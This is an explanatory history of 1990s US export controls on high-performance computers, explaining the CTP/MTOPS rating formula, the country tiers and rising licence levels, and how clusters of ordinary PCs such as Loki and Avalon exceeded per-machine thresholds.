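# Commodity computer clusters and the limits of per-system computing thresholds

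## What did the computer export rules of the 1990s limit, and what is a cluster?

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of fast computers according to the speed of each machine. Sellers needed a government licence above a set speed, which was lower for countries that Washington trusted less. A computer cluster is a group of separate, ordinary computers networked to work on one problem. Each computer can be well below the licence threshold while the cluster is far above it. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the executive branch for Congress, called the controls ineffective for that reason in its report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. Governments have since set limits on AI chips and on the computing used to train AI models, and there too small amounts of computing can add up to large ones.

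### Why fast computers needed a licence

Export officials call a product "dual-use" if it has both civilian and military uses, as when a weather service and a weapons laboratory use the same model of computer. American policy on dual-use goods tried to balance selling them abroad against keeping a military lead and slowing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the executive branch named nuclear weapons programmes, cryptology (the making and breaking of codes), conventional weapons and military operations as the uses that mattered. GAO also noted that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not worked out how particular countries might use fast computers for these purposes, or how fast the computers would have to be.

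McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) pointed out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that many experts thought ordinary commercial computers good enough for designing such a weapon. Very fast machines matter more for later, more refined generations of weapons because they can simulate an explosion. The simulation depends on program codes and measurements that come partly from real tests. Few countries have carried out such tests, and they guard the results closely. A country with test data can therefore replace some of its tests with computer runs and hide its progress, but a country without the data gains much less from the same computer.

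The government also had reasons to keep the controls narrow. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the licensing system, listed the President's goals for it in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The bureau was to match controls to the risk in each destination, spare the American computer industry needless obstacles to legitimate sales, and keep track of where fast computers went.

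### One speed rating for each machine

The official rating, composite theoretical performance (CTP), was an estimate of how many operations a computer could carry out each second under ideal conditions, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials and manufacturers calculated it from the machine's design rather than by running real programs.

A desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III processor performed at about 1,300 MTOPS, according to *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, the Arms Control Association's news report on the July 1999 changes.

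Limits based on each machine's rating suited the market when the controls began. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the world had only a few supercomputers before the 1990s, American firms made almost all of them, and their ratings were in the low hundreds of MTOPS. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers rated above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. Fast computers were still almost exclusively stand-alone machines, so a government could control access to computing power by controlling the sale of individual machines.

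A single number was also easy to apply. In 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration told exporters to judge a computer by its CTP "to the exclusion of other technical parameters", apart from a few features that mattered for missiles or for converting signals. In the bureau's example, a seller could ship a graphics workstation rated at 5,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer in India without applying for a licence, however fast its graphics accelerator was. Using one scale for all computers let the government set different thresholds for different countries too.

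### Four tiers of countries

The rule of January 1996 placed every country in one of four tiers. Tier 1 consisted of Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand and Turkey, which could buy computers of any speed without a licence. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America, South Korea, the countries of South-East Asia, South Africa and several Central European states, where sales of computers above 10,000 MTOPS needed a licence. Tier 4 consisted of states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria), which in effect could not buy fast computers.

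Most of the argument was about tier 3. GAO counted 50 countries in it in 1996, among them China, Russia, India and Israel, and 52 by the end of 2000. Washington wanted to sell these countries ordinary computers but withhold the fastest ones. The 1996 rule therefore allowed civilian customers in tier 3 to receive machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military customers only up to 2,000. Laboratories that worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles did not qualify for the higher civilian limit.

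The figures came partly from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. According to GAO's (1998) summary in a companion report, the study placed applications important to national security programmes at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 and above. It also concluded that trying to control anything below 7,000 would be too expensive for government and industry, become less and less effective, and damage the credibility of the controls. The administration similarly expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available worldwide within two years.

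So the lower limit on the controls depended on what foreign buyers could already get as well as on military judgement, and it had to rise as mass-market computers became more powerful.

### How the tier 3 levels rose

The market moved quickly, and the civilian licence level for tier 3 rose five times between August 1999 and March 2002. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which made the August 1999 rise, acknowledged that wide commercial sale had made computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable". Intel expected to sell chips rated above 5,000 MTOPS within a year, according to the Arms Control Association, and hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized firms were about to buy machines with several processors. The Defense Department accepted the new levels but insisted on keeping the distinction between civilian and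 military buyers and rejected a proposal to raise the levels automatically.

A second rise followed seven months later, in a rule the bureau published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (2000). The split lasted only until October 2000. In *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration explained that the split had rested on a technical judgement that eight-processor systems were harder to obtain, or to assemble from smaller ones, than four-processor systems. By October, buyers everywhere could get the processors, circuit boards and operating systems, and the agencies no longer saw a difference.

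Sources give two dates for the 28,000 MTOPS level that this rule introduced. The President announced it on 3 August 2000, and GAO described it as taking effect immediately, but the rule that changed the law took effect on 13 October.

In January 2001 the level tripled to 85,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) attributed the increase to the wide availability of computing power, explicitly including power obtained by clustering personal computers. The same rule merged tier 2 into tier 1. The last increase, to 190,000, appeared in the Federal Register (2002). McLoughlin and Fergusson relay reports that Intel's new Itanium processor prompted it, because a popular server with 32 of these processors was rated at about 190,000 MTOPS.

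Anyone who checks these figures against the sources will meet two other sets of numbers that look like licence levels.

After reports that American supercomputers had reached Russian and Chinese military research sites, Congress passed a law in November 1997 that required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before shipping certain machines to tier 3 countries, even when no licence was necessary. For example, if a Chinese university had ordered a computer rated at 10,000 MTOPS in April 2000, the seller would have needed no licence, because the civilian licence level was 20,000, but would have had to file a notice, because the notification level was 6,500. The bureau passed such notices to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and if any of them objected in writing within ten days, the seller needed a licence. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* counted only 141 computers for certain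 sensitive countries that required a licence, 3.4 percent of the total. Notification levels changed on a different schedule from licence levels because the law imposed a waiting period after each report to Congress. The bureau's guide for exporters, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, listed both kinds of level with their dates.

The other set of limits determined when a computer entered the general list of controlled goods. The United States agreed this level with other exporting states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the Cold War export-control body CoCom in 1996. The level rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in March 2000, and from 28,000 to 190,000 in December 2003, according to the renamed Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). By then, the tier 3 licence level had been 190,000 for 21 months.

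The table gives the highest rating a computer could have for a seller to ship it to tier 3 without a licence, and the notification level. All figures are in MTOPS.

| In force from | Military buyers | Civilian buyers | Notice required above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | no requirement until the 1997 law, then 2,000 |
| 3 August 1999 | 2,000 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| 23 January 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
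| 10 March 2000 | 6,500 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| 14 August 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| 13 October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
| 19 January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 12,500 (28,000 from 26 February, 85,000 from 20 March) |
| 3 March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The licence level rose about 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military buyers in a little over six years. Throughout that period, the level applied to a single machine.

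### Processors, nodes and networks

A processor is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. The simplest computer has one processor, which works through a calculation step by step. Engineers can speed up the calculation by building a faster processor or by dividing the work among several, which is called parallel processing.

The work of forecasting the weather can be divided among many processors. The program splits the map into a grid and computes, for every cell, what the air will do in the next few minutes. Sixteen processors can each take a sixteenth of the map. But the air in one region affects the air in the next, so after every time step each processor needs the newest values from the edges of its neighbours' regions. Parallel computers differ mainly in how their processors get those values.

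In a shared-memory machine, all the processors read and write one common memory, so each can look up another's values directly. This is fast and convenient for the programmer, but the manufacturer has to build special circuits that connect every processor to the memory and keep the processors' copies of its data consistent. These circuits become harder and more expensive to build as the number of processors grows.

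With message passing, each processor or small group of processors has its own memory, which the others cannot access. The program has to pack the border values into a message and send it over a network, and the receiving side has to unpack it. Each processor or group, together with its memory, is a node, and the links between nodes are the interconnect.

Engineers describe an interconnect by two numbers. Bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, and latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message is. Roughly,

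time for one message = latency + (size of message ÷ bandwidth).

A link with a latency of 100 microseconds and a bandwidth of 10 million bytes per second (round figures, for illustration) takes 200 microseconds to deliver a 1,000-byte message, half of it latency and half transmission. In that time, a processor that does 500 million operations per second could do 100,000 operations. If the program can do other work while it waits, or rarely sends messages, the loss is small. A program that has to stop and exchange a few bytes after every few thousand operations will spend nearly all its time waiting, and more bandwidth will hardly help because the delay is mostly latency.

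A cluster is a message-passing computer whose nodes are complete computers. Each node has its own processor or processors, memory and operating system, and could run without the network. McLoughlin and Fergusson call clustering the most common form of parallel processing, and describe it as independent computers that hardware, software and a network join into a single system. Some large supercomputers also pass messages between separate memories, but their manufacturers design the interconnect and sell the whole machine as one product. GAO published photographs of two clusters built from off-the-shelf parts such as personal computers and monitors, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and the other at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country.

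Export controls apply to a computer as it is sold. A server with sixteen processors is one product, and its single rating, which the seller knows before shipping it, covers all sixteen. Sixteen personal computers are sixteen products, which the buyer can connect into a cluster after delivery. In 1999 each would have rated about 1,300 MTOPS, below even the limit of 2,000 for military buyers in tier 3. Their ratings add up to 20,800, well above the civilian limit of 12,300 that came in that August, though this sum overstates the cluster's performance because it leaves out the time that the nodes spend on messages.

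### Three premises of a workable control

The clearest statement of what such controls depend on came from Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. The Commerce Department, which released the study together with the Defense Department, presented it as part of the periodic review of computer controls that President Clinton had decided on in 1993. The study's framework has three premises, and all of them must hold if the policy is to be effective:

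- There are problems of great importance to national security that people cannot solve, or can solve only in a badly degraded form, without high-performance computers.
- There are countries of concern to the United States with the scientific and military means to pursue these problems.
- High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

The policy depends on all three premises. Withholding computers achieves nothing if the work can be done without them, if no country of concern has the physicists and test data to use them, or if anyone can buy them anywhere. The 1998 study concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It found many military applications, but it was increasingly hard to name any that strongly satisfied all three premises.

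Clusters bear mainly on the premise about controllable features. Older supercomputers were easy to control because few firms made them and few customers bought them, whereas cluster components are widely sold and hard to control. The Arms Control Association reported that John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, said in July 1999 that it was impossible in practice to control microprocessors that sold in the hundreds of thousands each month. He was defending higher limits on single machines, but clusters are built from the same kind of goods. Officials had already noted the trend in January 1996, when the Bureau of Export Administration's background to its new rule listed fast communication links, and software that let difficult problems run in parallel and on networks, among the forces changing the computer market.

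If a weapons calculation needs processors to exchange data so constantly that a network of personal computers runs it badly, a buyer still wants a large single machine. Export controls that require a licence for that machine therefore still withhold something useful.

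## How did linked ordinary PCs reach controlled performance levels?

The project that made clusters of ordinary PCs popular began in 1994 at a NASA laboratory that wanted a cheaper computer for its scientists. By 1999, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS. That was ten times the level at which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a licence for a single machine.

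### A workstation for under $50,000

Fast computers had been too expensive for most scientists. A Cray-2, a leading supercomputer of the mid-1980s, cost between $12 million and $17 million. Few people outside government laboratories and national computing centres could use one, according to *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (Bader, 2026), a history by an engineer who built one of the early clusters. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which processed satellite images, wanted a machine for a single scientist that cost less than $50,000 and could do a billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). These operations are the additions and multiplications that make up most scientific computing.

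Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker of Goddard proposed building it out of PCs. Merkey's *Beowulf History* dates their first sketches to late 1993 and the project's start to early 1994. Sterling named the machine Beowulf after the hero of the Old English poem, and for ten years he and Becker said the name stood for a small fighter taking on stronger opponents. Sterling later admitted that he had picked it in a hurry because an administrator was demanding a project name, and had invented the explanation afterwards.

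The prototype had 16 PCs with Intel DX4 processors, a late version of the 486 chip in many office computers. The builders connected them with Ethernet, the standard office network, and used channel bonding so each PC could send data over more than one Ethernet line at once. The system cost about $40,000.

Its builders made modest claims for it. They designed it for one user at a time and put disk access ahead of arithmetic speed, because NASA had found that faster access to stored data did far more to shorten a scientist's waiting time. In 1995 they wrote that they meant to exploit only "the first order of magnitude in parallelism", or roughly ten processors working together. Two years later they still described PC clusters as a complement to commercial supercomputers.

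### Why it worked in the 1990s

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin and at Berkeley had already explored clusters of workstations, which were more powerful and expensive than PCs. The Computer History Museum's *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters* attributes the small number of such systems to their cost, customised hardware and proprietary software. The Goddard group avoided all three by using only mass-market parts and free software.

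Mass-market processors had become fast enough to be worth linking. In 1988 the fastest microprocessor could do about 1 million FLOP/s and a Cray processor 200 million, according to the U.S. House Select Committee that investigated China's acquisition of American technology. Ten years later the figures were 600 million and 2 billion, so the Cray's lead had shrunk from 200-fold to about threefold. Manufacturers made only hundreds of supercomputer processors a year, but they could spread the cost of designing a microprocessor over hundreds of thousands of chips. PCs also offered much more computing for the money than scientific workstations. In *Beowulf*, a 1997 paper from the Goddard project, Ridge, Becker and colleagues gave this price gap and the rapid improvement in PC chips as the reasons PC clusters had become worthwhile.

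Networks also became faster and cheaper. The original Ethernet carried 10 million bits per second, and its successor, Fast Ethernet, carried 100 million, or 12.5 million bytes. Prices fell quickly once the equipment sold in large numbers. In September 1996 a 16-port Fast Ethernet switch was the most expensive single item in one 16-node cluster, but by the time the builders described the machine in Linux Journal, the switch was available for less than $2,500. Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the House committee that networking added only about 10 percent to the cost of the computers in a large system. GAO later cited a Livermore estimate of 10 to 30 percent.

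Each node also needed an operating system. Linux was free, and engineers could alter its code to suit a cluster. In *Avalon*, a paper on a later cluster at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Warren, Hagberg and colleagues considered Linux the main reason parallel computers built from mass-market hardware had become practical.

Finally, clusters needed software for sending messages between nodes. PVM (Parallel Virtual Machine) and MPI (Message Passing Interface) gave programmers ready-made commands for this, so they could send data to another node without knowing anything about the network card. MPI is a standard, which free libraries such as MPICH and LAM implement. Commercial parallel computers used the same system software, so programming a cluster was no different from programming most of them, according to the Livermore analysis that GAO cited. By the late 1990s, universities were teaching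 these techniques to undergraduates.

### Loki and Hyglac

In May 1996 Los Alamos turned down a request for research funds to build a cluster. By September the laboratory's astrophysicist Michael Warren and his colleagues had built one anyway, for $63,000. The cluster, Loki, had 16 Pentium Pro processors running at 200 MHz, linked by Fast Ethernet. Hyglac, its counterpart at the California Institute of Technology, used the same processors and had a list price of just over $48,500. Both ran Linux on every node.

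Warren's group tested Loki on a simulation of galaxy formation that tracked 9.75 million particles attracting one another by gravity. The program, a treecode, saved work by treating a distant clump of particles as a single object. Loki won the 1997 Gordon Bell prize for price and performance with this simulation. The builders later reported that their next cluster ran it 7.7 times faster, at 6.78 billion FLOP/s, which implies about 0.88 billion FLOP/s for Loki.

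This was close to NASA's target of a billion FLOP/s, and the builders estimated that by August 1997 Loki's parts would have cost less than $25,000.

ASCI Red, a much more expensive computer, used the same Pentium Pro chip. Intel built it for Sandia National Laboratories at a cost of about $46 million, with 9,216 processors and custom links that carried 800 million bytes per second, 64 times the rate of Fast Ethernet. *Pentium Pro inside* (1997) reports that a treecode simulation of 322 million particles ran at 170 billion FLOP/s on 4,096 of its processors, or about 42 million FLOP/s per processor, compared with 55 million on Loki.

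The comparison favours Loki because each of its processors handled nearly eight times as many particles, so it could do more computing for each exchange of data, and had only 15 others to exchange data with. But it still shows that a cheap network could keep these chips busy on some serious scientific problems if the cluster was small.

### Avalon

In March 1998 the same Los Alamos group ordered 70 computers for a larger system. Their Alpha processors, made by Digital Equipment Corporation, ran at 533 MHz. The Alpha was faster than the Pentium Pro, and each processor could in theory do 1.07 billion FLOP/s. The memory, disks and network cards were ordinary PC parts.

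The computers arrived on 10 April with Linux already installed. The network cards the group had planned to use did not work with the new circuit boards, so it tried another manufacturer's cards and ordered those instead. Unpacking and cabling took 28 hours of labour. The cluster, named Avalon, was running on 13 April and had cost $152,175.

The builders were rushing to meet a 15 April deadline for the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 most powerful computers that the Universities of Tennessee and Mannheim had published twice a year since June 1993. The list ranks computers by Linpack, a test in which they solve a very large set of linear equations. On 11 April, eight of Avalon's processors reached 2.1 billion FLOP/s. Two days later, 64 processors reached 11.2 billion, and by the deadline 68 processors had reached 16.8 billion. The group then replaced the core of the MPICH message-passing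 library, which had 250,000 lines of code, with its own library, SWAMPI, which had about 2,000. The result rose to 19.3 billion the same day on the same hardware.

TOP500 lists the theoretical peak of those 68 processors as 72.5 billion FLOP/s, so Linpack ran at 27 percent of peak. Avalon's largest scientific job that spring, a simulation of a shock wave passing through 60 million atoms, averaged 9.4 billion operations per second, or about 13 percent of peak. It performed 1.12 × 10¹⁶ operations in 332 hours. The press office of Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that no processor had suffered a hardware failure or system crash in six weeks.

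In Route Fifty's *70 CPUs add up to big power* (1998), Warren said that Avalon was within a factor of two or three of 64-processor commercial parallel computers from Silicon Graphics, Cray and IBM that cost $1 million or more. The commercial machines were still faster, but Avalon delivered more performance for the money.

The builders doubled Avalon to 140 nodes in September 1998, bringing its total price to $313,082. The itemised bill provides a rare check on estimates of how much a network added to a cluster's cost. Four Fast Ethernet switches, a faster central switch and the modules linking them cost $41,898, about 13 percent of the total, excluding the network cards, which were included in each node's price. The software was free, and four people maintained the machine in their spare time, spending a combined total of less than ten hours a week. The machine room's air conditioning caused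 most of the downtime.

With 140 nodes, Avalon reached 48.6 billion FLOP/s on Linpack, against a peak of 149.2 billion, and rose from 314th to 113th place on the TOP500. Its builders estimated that it would have ranked about 50th on a list based on theoretical peak. The peak-based rank is more relevant to export controls, since CTP was also a theoretical rating. The builders also counted only 12 countries with a faster computer in November 1997.

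### One computation on many nodes

These machines reached useful speeds because many scientific problems, like weather forecasting, divide into blocks that need only a little of each other's data. Programmers call this division domain decomposition. Each node stores its own block of the grid and a copy of the adjacent layer of cells from each neighbouring block. In each time step, every node updates its own cells, then uses MPI or PVM to send the new values on each face of its block to the neighbour on that side. It updates its copies with the values it receives in return.

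How well the cluster performs depends on the ratio of communicating to computing, and the programmer's choice of blocks largely decides that ratio.

An example shows how much it can vary. If a cubic grid with 256 cells on each side is divided among 64 nodes, each node has a cube of 64 × 64 × 64 cells. If a node does 100 million operations per second and each cell needs 100 operations per time step, the node updates a million cells per second. These figures are plausible for the period, since Avalon averaged about 97 million FLOP/s per node on the galaxy simulation.

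Each node updates 262,144 cells in 0.262 seconds, then sends six messages, one for each face. A face has 4,096 cells at 40 bytes each, so each message contains 163,840 bytes. Sending one message over Fast Ethernet, at 12.5 million bytes per second, takes 13.1 milliseconds, plus a network delay of 0.1 milliseconds. The six messages together take 79 milliseconds if the node sends them one after another and does no other work meanwhile.

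The speed-up is the time that one node would need for the whole job divided by the time that the cluster needs. With 64 nodes,

speed-up = 64 ÷ (1 + communication time ÷ computing time).

Here the ratio of communication to computing is 0.079 ÷ 0.262, or about 0.30, and the cluster, with 64 times the processors of a single PC, does the job about 49 times as fast.

With only 64 cells on each side of the grid, each node gets a cube of 16 × 16 × 16 cells. The node finishes computing in 4.1 milliseconds but needs 5.5 milliseconds to exchange its borders, so the speed-up falls to 27. A block a quarter as wide has a sixty-fourth of the cells but a sixteenth of the surface, so communication shrinks much less than computing does.

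The table adds a faster network to the comparison, one that carries 100 million bytes per second with a delay of 0.01 milliseconds. These are again round figures for illustration.

| For each time step on 64 nodes | Grid of 256 cells a side | Grid of 64 cells a side |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per node | 262,144 | 4,096 |
| Computing time | 262 ms | 4.1 ms |
| Communication time, Fast Ethernet | 79 ms | 5.5 ms |
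| Speed-up, Fast Ethernet | 49 | 27 |
| Communication time, faster network | 9.9 ms | 0.67 ms |
| Speed-up, faster network | 62 | 55 |

The faster network helps a little on the large grid and doubles the speed on the small one. Adding nodes to the slow network is a poor substitute for a faster one. Going from 64 to 512 nodes on Fast Ethernet makes the small grid run only about four times faster, reaching a speed-up of 112, because each node has a tiny block and spends most of its time exchanging borders.

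Real programs also lose time in ways the example leaves out. Some nodes finish late and hold up the rest, and the software that manages the messages uses processor time. Warren and colleagues found that the standard internet protocol they used for messages caused problems when more than 100 of Avalon's processors worked on one job.

On the other hand, linking nodes combines their memory as well as their speed. If each cell of the large grid also takes 40 bytes to store, the whole grid needs about 670 million bytes. That is more than twice the memory of one Avalon node, but 64 nodes could hold it easily.

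### Faster networks

Builders who wanted to run more demanding programs could buy a better network. Myrinet, a commercial network for clusters, had much more bandwidth and less delay than Ethernet. Bader used it in April 1998 for the prototype of Roadrunner, a Linux cluster at the University of New Mexico, and put the network's total bandwidth at about 256 times that of the standard Ethernet in the Beowulf machines. An enlarged Roadrunner went into service a year later as a shared computer for scientists across the United States.

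Myrinet had competitors. The House committee counted at least seven high-performance network technologies on the market, with speeds of roughly 100 million bytes per second or more. One was Gigabit Ethernet, an open standard for which 74 companies had promised to develop products. The committee listed typical prices of $2,000 for a switch, $1,500 for an interface card and $100 for a cable. It also reported that communication in clusters of off-the-shelf parts had come within 50 percent of the speed in manufacturer-assembled parallel computers.

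Bader sharply distinguishes Roadrunner from the Beowulf clusters, which he describes as single-user machines with tens of processors. That fits the NASA prototype, but Avalon had 140 nodes on Fast Ethernet, about ten regular users and another 50 developing programs. He is also defending the importance of his own design. His point about networks still holds, as the small grid in the example shows. A cheap network was enough for some programs, but others needed something like Myrinet before a cluster was of much use.

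### From 38,000 to 70,000 MTOPS

The cluster builders measured their machines in FLOP/s, while export officials used MTOPS. The House committee rated Avalon, in its original 70-processor form, at 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian licence level for tier 3 at the time.

The committee did not regard Avalon as a special case. Based on what Livermore officials had told it, the committee concluded that, up to about 50,000 MTOPS, any country's computing power was limited only by how much it could spend on off-the-shelf networking.

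In May 1999 the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government specialists that advised the Commerce Department, gave a higher estimate. It reported that people had already built clusters of readily available components with performance up to about 70,000 MTOPS. Livermore confirmed the figure in February 2000. GAO relied on it in concluding that the controls were ineffective, but did not name the clusters. The figure is believable, since the enlarged Avalon would have rated about 76,000 MTOPS if its rating had doubled with the number of nodes.

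The 70,000 MTOPS figure is a sum of node ratings, which ignores the time that nodes spend exchanging messages. In the illustrative example above, the 64 nodes would have the same combined rating on either grid, although they were nearly twice as effective on the large one. The figure is therefore the most that such clusters could do in principle, and a buyer with an unsuitable program would have got far less.

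Even so, that figure was far above the limits. The tier 3 licence level of October 2000 was only two-fifths of it.

### Clusters on the TOP500

According to its builders, Avalon was the first Linux cluster to appear on the TOP500, in June 1998. Most machines on the list at the time were designed and sold by manufacturers as complete systems. The House committee reported that massively parallel processors, supercomputers with hundreds or thousands of linked processors, made up more than half of all supercomputers installed worldwide.

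Faster systems quickly overtook Avalon. TOP500's *Los Alamos National Laboratory /CNLS* page shows it ranked 113th in November 1998, 160th in June 1999, 265th that November and 363rd in June 2000, although its performance had not declined.

Seven years after Avalon's debut, Route Fifty's *The inside story of the Beowulf saga* (2005) reported that clusters made up more than half of the TOP500 list. By 2017 every computer on the list ran Linux, according to Bader. He credits the later supercomputers less to Beowulf's plain Ethernet than to the design he had used in Roadrunner, which joined mass-market processors with a fast, specialised network.

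## Why did the control formula and licence rules miss clusters?

Exporters calculated the CTP of one machine at a time, and the Commerce Department instructed them to ignore other computers that the machine could reach over an ordinary network. The licence rules applied to the machine as the seller shipped it. A buyer who linked several machines after delivery could own a much faster computer whose CTP nobody had calculated.

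The department printed the formula in a technical note at the end of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the *Commerce Control List* (2001) in the Export Administration Regulations.

### The rating of one processor

The calculation starts with the "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit, which is the part of a processor that adds or multiplies. One chip may contain several. The exporter first works out how many operations each element can do per second. For an element that does floating-point arithmetic,

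R = the larger of 1 ÷ (time for one addition) and 1 ÷ (time for one multiplication).

R is in millions of operations per second when the times are in microseconds. Many processors start a new operation every clock cycle, before the previous one finishes, and for these the exporter uses one cycle as the time. For an element that does two additions per cycle, the time is half a cycle. The formula triples the addition time of elements that handle only fixed-point numbers (in practice, whole numbers), which cuts their rate to a third.

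The exporter then adjusts for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the element works on:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL ÷ 96).

For 64-bit numbers the bracket equals 1, and for 32-bit numbers it equals two-thirds. TP is the element's theoretical performance in MTOPS.

Suppose a 500 MHz processor, with a cycle time of 0.002 microseconds, does one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication in each cycle. An element that performs different kinds of operations in the same cycle counts as several elements, so this processor has two, each with a TP of 500 MTOPS.

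The inputs to the control formula came from the manufacturer. Exporters used the shortest operation times the manufacturer certified, and had to assume that elements worked simultaneously if the manufacturer claimed so in a manual or brochure.

### Adding processors together

To rate several elements together, the exporter lists them from fastest to slowest, counts the fastest in full and multiplies each of the others by a coefficient below 1:

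CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ.

The coefficients represent how strongly the elements are connected. If the elements share memory, every coefficient is 0.75. The processor in the example therefore rates 500 + 0.75 × 500 = 875 MTOPS. Two such processors sharing one memory have four elements and rate 500 + 3 × 375 = 1,625 MTOPS, a little less than twice 875.

The loss is small because each processor's own rating already includes most of the discounts. This explains two figures that GAO took from the President's August 2000 report to Congress. The industry expected a new chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS that autumn, and a four-processor computer using it that would rate about 24,000. The exporter applies the discounts to the elements inside the chips, so the only new loss is that one element in the whole computer counts in full instead of one on each chip. Counting one whole chip in full and the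 other three at 0.75 would give only 19,825.

Elements with separate memories get lower coefficients as their number grows, and the coefficients also depend on the speed of the links.

| Place in the list, fastest first | Coefficient with shared memory | Coefficient with separate memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 | 0.75 × k |
| 33 to 64 | 0.75 | 0.60 × k |
| 65 to 256 | 0.75 | 0.45 × k |
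| above 256 | 0.75 | 0.30 × k |

In the control formula, k is the total data rate of an element's links divided by 20 million bytes per second, capped at 1. A link that carries 10 million bytes per second therefore halves the coefficient. The exporter ignores k for elements 2 to 12 if each rates above 50 MTOPS, as almost any processor did by the late 1990s.

Many parallel computers have several processors sharing memory in each node and a network between the nodes. The exporter first rates each shared-memory group, then combines the groups using the coefficients for separate memories. These coefficients still depend on the number of elements, not nodes, so a machine whose nodes contain many elements soon reaches the lower ones.

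The formula could therefore have rated a cluster. For 64 identical nodes with one element each, adding the coefficients gives a rating about 43 times that of one node if the links are fast enough for k to equal 1, and about 31 times with Fast Ethernet, at 12.5 million bytes per second. In the earlier grid illustration, the speed-up on Fast Ethernet was 49 on the large grid and 27 on the small one. Because the cluster's real speed depended so much on the program, 31 would have been a fair single estimate.

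### The network exclusion

Exporters never had to make that estimate for an ordinary cluster. Under a note to the formula, CTP values "are not to be aggregated" for local area networks, wide area networks, shared input/output connections and devices, input/output controllers, and "any communication interconnection implemented by 'software'". The note covered Beowulf-style clusters on two grounds, because their nodes exchanged messages over Ethernet, a local area network, and used software such as MPI to do so.

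The next note required exporters to add up the performance of elements "specially designed to enhance performance by aggregation" that worked at the same time and shared memory, and of groups with separate memories that worked together through specially designed hardware. It covered commercial parallel computers with custom links between their nodes.

Whether a machine's additional nodes counted depended on the type of link between them, not its speed. Links of 20 million bytes per second were enough for k to reach its maximum, so the formula applied the full coefficients to a parallel computer with custom links of that speed. Gigabit Ethernet, an ordinary network standard, carried about six times as much, but the formula gave a cluster that used it no credit for its additional nodes.

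An exporter could have argued over whether Myrinet cards were ordinary network parts or specially designed hardware. The answer would have mattered to a firm selling a complete cluster abroad, but the question did not arise if the buyer ordered computers from one firm and network cards from another, because neither seller exported the cluster.

The Commerce Department gave no reason for the exclusion in the note, but there is an obvious practical one. If an office linked 100 desktop computers of 1,300 MTOPS each so that staff could share files and printers, their ratings would add up to 130,000 MTOPS. If exporters had to count every computer on a local network, the department would have been licensing office equipment. The seller of a desktop computer also could not know how many others the customer would eventually connect to it. Leaving networks out meant that the rating depended only on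 facts the seller knew, and few people at the time used office networks for large calculations.

### The machine as shipped

The rules also missed later upgrades to single machines, because export officials applied the threshold to a computer's performance with the processors it contained at the time of sale. GAO gave the example of a computer exported from the United States with one of its four processor slots filled. It would probably need no licence, and the buyer could later buy three more uncontrolled processors and plug them in.

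A four-slot computer with one 6,100 MTOPS chip would have shipped below 6,500 MTOPS, the level at which computers entered the general list of controlled goods in 2000. Filling the other slots would have raised it to about 24,000, still below the tier 3 licence level of 28,000. An eight-slot computer with four of these chips would have shipped at about 24,000, and filling the other slots would have raised it to roughly 48,000, well above the licence level.

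A November 1998 Defense Department study described how a foreign buyer could use this gap. The buyer could notify the Commerce Department of a purchase below the licence level, then 7,000 MTOPS for civilian customers in tier 3, and later upgrade the computer with processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS, which would not require notification.

The regulations already addressed part of the problem. A Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (1998) confirmed that exporters could not use the licence exception, which let computers go to tier 3 without a licence, for parts they knew would take a computer past the limit. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration restated this duty for the new limit, so that from 26 February 2001 an exporter needed a licence for any item it knew would raise a previously exported computer above 28,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation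 of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP with another measure, but the bureau kept a ban on known upgrades past the limit, stated in the new unit.

The ban depended on what the exporter knew. Under the regulations, knowledge included awareness that something was highly probable, and an exporter could not escape the ban by deliberately avoiding the facts. But a dealer who sold a few processors to a customer in India or Russia usually had no reason to know which computer they were for.

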